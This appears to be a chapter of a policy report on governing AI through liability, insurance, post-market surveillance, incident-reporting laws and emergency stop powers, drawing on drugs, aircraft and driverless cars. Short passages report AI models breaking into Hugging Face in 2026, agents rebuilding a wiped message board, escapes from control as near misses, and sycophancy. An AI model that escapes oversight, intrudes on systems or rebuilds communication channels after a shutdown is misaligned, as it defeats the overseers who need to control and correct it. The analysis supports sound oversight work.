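Most countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished when Lanphear and colleagues wrote in September. Austria still had no government bill on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. It compensates individuals for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If the payments agent sends $5,000 to the wrong supplier, the company cannot claim the loss under the directive, and neither could an individual whose agent lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money.

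The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian legislator Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that the European Parliament is divided over reviving such rules.

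### A developer that cannot pay

Even perfect strict liability gives a developer too little incentive to take precautions if it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would cut this to 0.5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents an expected 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million of harm. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million, and it won't spend $30 million to save that amount.

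If A is the most the firm can pay, c the cost of the precaution and Δp the reduction in the probability of harm, the firm takes the precaution only if Δp × A is at least c. It therefore needs

A ≥ c/Δp = $30 million / 0.005 = $6 billion.

Under a negligence rule, a firm needs less wealth for liability to give it a reason to take the precaution. A firm that takes it owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so it saves the full 1% × A in expected liability.

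| What the firm can pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $3 billion | $15 million | $30 million |
| $6 billion | $30 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

Under negligence, a firm with $3 billion has enough to lose to make the $30 million precaution worthwhile. But the last column holds only if a court would blame the firm for omitting the precaution. If the court considers the harm unforeseeable, taking the precaution saves the firm nothing, however rich it is.

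A legislature could require developers to insure themselves, as most countries require of drivers. Cover of at least $6 billion would restore the incentive in the example, provided that the insurer lowers the premium by $30 million for a firm that takes the precaution. The insurer must be able to check the precaution and judge how much it helps. If it charges every developer the same, insurance weakens the incentive further, because the firm no longer risks even its own $1 billion. Some other worthwhile precautions would need more cover. For example, one that cost $45 million and prevented the same harm would need $9 billion.

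Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect the boilers. But *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do little to reduce the risks they cover. Insurers have long records of boiler explosions and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes, so they may not know which precautions justify a lower premium.

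Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The main worry is that many customers could claim at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Other insurers do offer cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against AI errors since 2018.

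If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, insurers would in effect have banned the product. That may be the right result for a very dangerous model, but legislators should choose it deliberately. They chose otherwise for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, as Kierans and colleagues describe, caps the American industry's liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance it can get. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute after a large accident, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Since operators pay for one another's accidents, they have a reason to watch one another. Victims should get paid quickly up to the cap, but liability gives nobody an incentive to prevent harm above it.

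### Paying for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes whose damages no company could afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability and for punitive damages after near misses, which are accidents that do limited harm but could easily have been far worse. If a model escaped its developer's control and crashed a few companies' servers, for example, the court would make the developer pay both for the harm to those companies and for the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

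As a simplified example, suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion from the developer after the catastrophe. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, an award of $1 billion after a near miss would make the developer expect to pay that $100 million. The developer would then have the right incentive before the release, whether or not a catastrophe ever happened.

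This loses much of liability's appeal, because the court must estimate the probability of something that did not happen. If the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the right award is $10 billion. Two honest experts could easily disagree by more than that amount about an AI model. But a jury would have an actual accident to study, which a regulator does not have before release.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be acceptable, and that juries may not use such awards to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil accepts that his proposal would require changes in the law, including allowing punitive damages against developers who were not malicious or reckless. A company that might owe $1 billion for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it, even though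 other developers need to know about it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against such catastrophes and charge each a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. Developers would pay even if there was never a near miss. But the fee works much like a tax on expected harm, so it would again depend on a forecast.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is more sceptical of liability in general. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers certified by government-supervised private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers would know in advance what the certifier expects, whereas they seldom know what a jury will expect. But the certifier would have to know which safeguards to ask for, and victims of misuse could not sue the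 company most likely to have the money to pay them.

### Whether liability makes products safer

The evidence from other industries is mixed, and one of the best studies found that accidents fell when liability ended. In 1994, the US Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cut-off and found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% once the exemption applied.

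The manufacturers had built these aircraft many years earlier, so a change in design cannot explain the drop. Helland and Tabarrok attribute it to owners and pilots taking more care because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They flew less at night, for example, and filed flight plans more often. The types of accident that pilots could do most to prevent became noticeably less common.

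The study is good evidence that manufacturers' liability can make users less careful. It can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had led manufacturers to design safer aircraft, the effect that matters most for a new AI model. It also concerns pilots, who can do a lot to prevent accidents. A company that sets the spending limit for its payments agent can also do a lot to prevent harm, but a patient whose hospital uses a faulty diagnostic model can't. The EU's directive lets courts reduce an award if the victim was partly at fault, which should preserve some of the user's incentive to be careful.

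*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies how liability affects new products. Around 1990, many jaw implants made by Vitek, a small American company, failed and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

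Galasso and Luo compared patenting of implants and other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from liability.

The drop in patents did not necessarily leave patients worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. The study also concerns suppliers who earned very little from the product and could easily leave the market, unlike an AI company whose main business is its model. These suppliers are more like firms that contribute a small part of an AI system, such as a data set or a free software library. If the developer of a medical AI went bankrupt, the people it had harmed would have the same reason to sue these firms as Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring the main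 developer to carry insurance.

In an earlier study, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that innovation can also move towards safety. After newspapers reported in 2009 that hospital scanners had given patients far too much radiation, companies patented more technology for controlling the dose. Customers and regulators were also alarmed, so the increase can't be attributed to liability alone.

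### Harms that rarely reach a court

Liability does little about harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a flattering chatbot leads millions of people to make slightly worse decisions, the total loss may be enormous, but hardly anyone would sue over their share. Lawyers can combine small claims into a class action, but they would still have to show that the chatbot, not the users' own judgment, led to the decisions.

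Other victims don't know whom to sue, or even that they have a claim. A job applicant rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a market report. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue an agent, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine what goals such a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and then trace these back to the people who made the relevant choices. That would help only if someone had recorded what each agent did.

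Time is a further limit. Under the EU directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company may also have closed by then.

Several of these difficulties arise together when a developer publishes a model's weights. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. If a two-person company downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sells the result, it is liable as the manufacturer, but it probably has neither the $6 billion nor an insurer.

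## Watching for harm after release

Victims can sue, and regulators can order changes, only after someone has linked the harm to the product. With thalidomide, that depended on a few observant doctors, but post-market surveillance makes the search systematic. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether an AI app that gives advice about medicines is putting some of its users in hospital. The agency's search has six steps, and a failure at any of them can hide the harm.

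| Step | What can go wrong | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Define a reportable event, such as a hospital stay within a week of following the advice | The definition leaves out the harm that occurs | People complain about something that no official count includes |
| Collect reports | Patients and doctors don't suspect the app, or don't bother to report | Hospital records contain many more cases than the agency received |
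| Count exposure (the denominator), here the number of people who followed the advice | Only the developer knows it, or nobody does | Reports rise, and nobody can tell whether the app got worse or just more popular |
| Compare the rate with what would have happened anyway | The app's users are sicker than the people in the comparison | Analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same reports |
| Investigate the cause | The developer has deleted the conversations or replaced the model | Cases stay open, or end as "cause unknown" |
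| Pass the finding to someone who can act | The person who knows has no authority, or has a reason to delay | Old emails later show that the company knew |

The agency can watch for harm without predicting how the app will fail, but it needs a definition of harm broad enough to include failures nobody has imagined. "Any unplanned hospital stay" works better than a list of known drug interactions.

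General Motors failed at the last two steps. By 2005, its engineers knew that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip and stall the engine. The company took years to connect this fault with airbags that failed to open, and it did not recall the cars until 2014. Staff at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had proposed investigating the airbags in 2007, but the agency decided against it. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

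### How under-reporting delays a warning

Suppose a million people use a product, and 20 of them a month would suffer a certain injury without it. The product doubles this to 40. An analyst who receives every report will notice the increase quickly, but one who receives only 5% of them has to distinguish an average of two reports a month from an average of one.

Let b be the number of background reports she expects each month, r the factor by which the product multiplies them, and t the number of months she waits. She expects bt reports if the product is harmless and rbt if it is harmful. Chance makes each count vary, typically by about its square root. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the harm, she has to wait until

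bt = ((1.645 + 0.842√r) / (r − 1))².

When the product doubles the rate, the right-hand side is about 8, so she must wait until she would have expected eight background reports. With full reporting, she expects 20 a month, so this takes 12 days. With 5% reporting, she expects one a month, so it takes eight months (an exact calculation for such small numbers gives about nine). By then the product has caused about 160 extra injuries, compared with eight under full reporting.

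A reporting rate of 5% is realistic. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that doctors and patients typically failed to report 94% of these effects.

Smaller effects take much longer to detect. If the product raises the injury rate by 20%, the analyst needs about 165 expected background reports, which takes eight months if every injury is reported and almost 14 years if only 5% are. The reporting rate can also change. If a newspaper story raises it from 5% to 10%, reports will double even if the product is harmless. And an agency that watches 1,000 combinations of product and injury will get about 50 false alarms at this standard of proof, so it must require stronger evidence and wait even longer.

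### What drug regulators find, and how late

In 2017, Downing and colleagues followed up all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that they found 123 new safety events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the agency's strongest), and 59 other safety announcements. These affected 32% of the drugs, and the median time from a drug's approval to its first event was 4.2 years. According to The Hospitalist, most of the trials the FDA uses to decide whether to approve a drug enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

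The study shows that surveillance finds many harms that trials miss, but finds them slowly. It can't show how much harm surveillance also missed, because a drug with no recorded safety event may be safe or may not have been checked. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved early on limited evidence later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Those actions included ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. Only six of the drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

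Voluntary reports work poorly when the harm is a common illness, as it was with the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck began selling in 1999. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so their doctors had little reason to blame an arthritis pill. Thalidomide injured far fewer people, but the injuries were so unusual that one doctor could notice a cluster.

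In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. A later trial that included a placebo settled the question, though Merck had begun it to find out whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel. Of about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its launch. Graham and colleagues, some of them FDA scientists, later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

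Partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system that does not wait for reports. That system, Sentinel, searches the insurance and hospital records of many millions of patients. Each insurer or hospital group keeps its own records, runs the FDA's query on them and sends back totals. The FDA learns how many people took a drug and how many fell ill, without collecting anyone's medical file. Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA, cited an estimate that the records of 100 million patients would have revealed the danger of Vioxx in about three months.

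Sentinel's pilot version found a harm that a very large trial had missed. A trial of RotaTeq, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in about 70,000 infants found no increase in a dangerous bowel blockage. Records of more than 500,000 first doses later showed about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, researchers would expect about half an extra case among the 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial, which is too few to detect.

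Records can also show that an alarmingly high count of reports is misleading. In 2011, the FDA received unusually many reports of bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner. Data from the pilot system showed no higher rate of bleeding than with warfarin, an older blood thinner. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they probably seldom reported it. The comparison was rough, and a later FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less in the brain.

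Sentinel covers only harms that lead to a diagnosis and a bill, and it works best when someone already has a suspicion to test. It would probably not show that an app had made its users more gullible.

### AI medical devices

The FDA still monitors medical devices mostly through reports, which contain little about AI. Babic and colleagues found in 2025 that people had filed 943 reports of malfunction or injury for about 820 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and that more than 98% of these concerned fewer than five devices. For many of the others, unreported faults are a more plausible explanation than near-perfect performance. If software and a radiologist both miss a tumor, the radiologist may never find out. A form for reporting malfunctions and injuries also suits a broken pump better than a model that has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients.

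In 2025, Lee and colleagues linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is early compared with the drug study. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more frequent for devices that nobody had tested on patients beforehand. Many of these faults were therefore probably predictable, and surveillance was making up for tests the makers had skipped.

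### Driverless cars

Surveillance works unusually well for driverless cars, because crashes are visible and at least one company publishes its mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle needs towing. It reports less serious crashes monthly, in most cases only if the damage exceeds $1,000. The duty to report begins when a crash is alleged, even if no one has verified it, so that the agency learns of it while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of driverless crashes a year.

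Turning such reports into a crash rate takes a lot of work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 incidents. They then excluded events such as a car running over small debris, and read the remaining 736 descriptions to judge whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. They judged that only 22% would have been reported. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

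Only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published enough mileage data for a rate to be calculated. From 2021 to 2024, its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, partly because about half of the cars that crashed were empty. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

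Other methods give similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest of the company's peer-reviewed studies, covered 56.7 million miles. Its main findings, as listed in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Insurance claims offer a separate check, because the other driver has a strong reason to file. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of the newest cars.

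These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but 50 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, Waymo would have had about one. It had none, but that would happen by luck about a third of the time even if its cars were as likely as human drivers to have a fatal crash. Waymo's mileage is growing quickly, however. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* reports more than 220 million miles by March 2026 and 45 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction from 48 to about three.

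Crash reports also leave out dangerous behavior that has not yet led to a crash. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that they don't count Waymos that pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles. School-bus cameras in Austin recorded Waymos passing stopped buses many times. Waymo changed its software, but the cars kept passing buses, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked. Someone outside the reporting system had to notice this problem, and children could have died if nobody had.

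IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report their monthly mileage for each location. NHTSA refused because it uses crash reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. A single strange crash can reveal a defect without mileage figures, but NHTSA also has to decide which crashes to investigate, and that is difficult without them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police that involved Waymo's cars, and 50 that involved cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Companies already know how far their cars drive, so reporting it would take little extra work.

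### Why chatbots are harder to watch

For cars, miles driven are a natural measure of exposure to risk, since a longer drive brings more chances to crash. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because a million requests to correct spelling expose people to less danger than a thousand conversations about whether to stop taking a medicine.

Even a good count may lack an expected rate to compare it with. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Police records of human drivers' crashes on the same streets provide a baseline for self-driving cars, but no similar record shows what would have happened to these ChatGPT users if they had talked to somebody else.

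Public lists of AI incidents can't fill the gap. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the number of reports depends on how dangerous a system is, how much people use it, and how likely they are to report a problem. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly press stories, held 75 incidents with automated vehicles for the decade to February 2025, and on average it recorded them 170 days late. To estimate the use of deepfakes (faked images and recordings of people), the researchers had to rely on how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. They suggest that expert panels should judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control, as health agencies do in an epidemic. This is sensible when a decision can't wait, though the panels would have the same poor data.

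Developers hold better data. OpenAI has already measured how often its models misbehave in real conversations, as part of its work on forecasting. A regulator could copy Sentinel by sending each large developer the same query to run on its own logs and collecting only the totals, which would protect users' privacy better than collecting the conversations. But AI companies would be counting their own failures, whereas the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel don't make the drugs they report on, so the regulator would need to audit some of the counts.

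Developers' logs also miss some uses of a model. Some business customers have their conversations deleted immediately. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see how it is used and may not know that the copy exists. A regulator then has to look for evidence of harm elsewhere, such as in banks' fraud records or companies' reports of computer break-ins. These can show that a type of harm is increasing, but often not which model caused it.

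### What AI developers have to report

Legislators have begun to require reports of serious incidents with the most capable models.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
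| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | With the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |

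The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, including small companies exempt from publishing a safety framework, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois's new law also requires incident reporting, according to AEI.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act goes beyond reports by requiring companies that sell high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. This is closer to Sentinel than to a system that relies on complaints, and it could reveal a slow loss of accuracy that no user would report. But the company again studies its own product, and the duty will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

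So far, the public has learned almost nothing from these reporting duties. The reports are largely confidential, and California law doesn't require the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce anonymized yearly summaries until January 2027. Most of what outsiders know about serious incidents comes from companies that chose to publish. Companies' practices varied widely before the laws took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described OpenAI's plans for responding to incidents but found no information about a reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

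California's definition has already missed important cases. It counts loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured, and no one was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. The legislators had roughly foreseen that a model might escape control, but they assumed that any case worth reporting would kill or injure someone.

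California is now reconsidering its AI safety laws. In August, OpenAI itself asked for stronger safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials will pick out the reports that matter.

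California does require one kind of report before anyone is hurt. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover only what the developer thought to assess, so they are least useful for behavior the developer did not expect.

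### Which harms surveillance catches

Surveillance works best when a harm is frequent, easy to trace to the product, and reversible. ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 met all three conditions. Millions of people saw the flattery, they knew it came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. For failures like this, a regulator can accept a lot of uncertainty before release, as long as someone monitors the product afterward and can act on problems.

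Incident reporting works much less well when the harm looks like something that happens anyway. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, each case would look ordinary, as the heart attacks from Vioxx did. Researchers would need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. A developer could provide one by giving some users a more cautious version of the model and comparing how both groups fare.

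Harms that take years to appear are even harder to detect. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers connected it with a rare cancer in daughters exposed in the womb, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. They could find the connection only because the cancer was so unusual in young women. If an AI model caused harm that took years to appear, the developer might by then have replaced the model and deleted its logs.

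The first report of a catastrophe may come too late, so surveillance helps only if it finds smaller warnings first. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots report mistakes and near misses. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report events that nobody else noticed. AI developers have no comparable reason to report that a model briefly escaped its controls, and SB 53 generally does not require them to do so if nobody was hurt. California may therefore never learn of many near misses that could warn it of something worse.

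## Stopping a system and revising the rules

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that a software fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency could have grounded the aircraft but relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the type the next day. The FAA waited two more days, until satellite data suggested the two flights had followed similar paths.

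The FAA knew about the danger and had the authority to act. A legislature that gives officials the power to withdraw a system also has to decide when they should use it.

### Designing a power to stop

| Choice | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Only the US health secretary in person can suspend a drug's approval at once as an "imminent hazard" | Hardly anyone uses it. A secretary has done so once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin |
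| How much proof it needs | If a carmaker refuses a recall, NHTSA has to prove the defect in court | The cars stay on the road during the case |
| Whether officials can act before harm | California can suspend a driverless-car permit for an "unreasonable risk" | Officials may stop a safe product |
| How fast it works | The FAA can ground an aircraft type by emergency order the same day | Officials wait for more certainty than they need |
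| How the company appeals | Cruise, a robotaxi company, had five days to challenge its suspension in 2023 | If an appeal lifts the stop, the company will appeal everything. If it doesn't, a mistaken stop may ruin the company first |

A brief emergency stop should require less proof than a civil lawsuit, in which an American regulator normally has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Suppose an AI medical app does $1 million of good a week, and a doctor reports a fault that would do $20 million of harm a week if it is real. Stopping the app for a week to investigate is worthwhile if the chance that the doctor is right exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In general, if stopping and restarting cost little, the chance has to exceed B/H, where B is the weekly benefit and H is the possible weekly harm.

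A low standard of proof could also let officials keep a product off the market because of a rumor. Legislators can reduce this danger by keeping the first stop short and requiring stronger evidence to extend it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI laboratories. A supervisor inside the laboratory, but not paid by it, could order a short emergency stop. Only an independent body could extend the stop, and the laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal.

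The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but the 737 MAX case supports their point.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract, because that needs no new law. They admit that a laboratory could leave the contract when a stop became expensive, and they expect a statute will have to follow. The EU already has a statute under which the European Commission has had the power, since August 2026, to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 relies on fines instead, and proposals in Britain would create a power to halt deployment.

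A stop also has to address the cause of the problem. According to a UN scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped a message board its AI agents had used during the 2026 incident in which they broke into Hugging Face. The agents built a new one within days of testing resuming.

### How California stopped Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

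By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) published. That day, Cruise staff met with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The staff did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a 45-second video of the accident, but a poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the dragging in it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly and asked about the car's second movement. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but the DMV did not get one for ten days. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency.

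On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get the permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Times of San Diego reports that the company had five days to challenge the decision.

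Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. On November 7, it recalled the software in 950 cars (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). With the new software, the car would have stayed where it was after the collision.

According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate is right, Cruise could expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions in another five million miles, so this fault alone was a fairly weak reason to stop all its driverless cars. A better reason was that Cruise had withheld information, because the DMV depends on companies to report what goes wrong and could not know what else Cruise had left out.

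Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and a mistaken belief that the video needed no explanation. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. Quinn Emanuel attributed the gaps in Cruise's first written reports to lawyers who misunderstood what NHTSA required, but Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

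In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition (GM, 2024). The suspension probably contributed, since Cruise lost time while its competitors kept driving, but GM did not mention it in its statement.

California acted 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. GM, by contrast, took about nine years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Several things made the faster stop possible:

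- Cruise needed a permit, so the DMV could suspend it without first winning a lawsuit.
- Cruise or GM owned every car, so nobody had to trace and persuade thousands of owners.
- Engineers could update the software remotely. NHTSA records that Cruise sent the correction to its supervised test cars over the air.
- Few people depended on the service, and passengers could take another taxi.

The power to stop the cars also had to belong to the right agency. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the DMV shares authority over driverless cars with the state's utilities commission. The city had asked that commission to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand, but it could not stop the cars itself.

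### What it costs to undo a decision

Products usually become harder to withdraw as more people depend on them. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) work out how this should affect the original approval decision. Their main example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed it in 2014 but sued six years later, partly to undo it.

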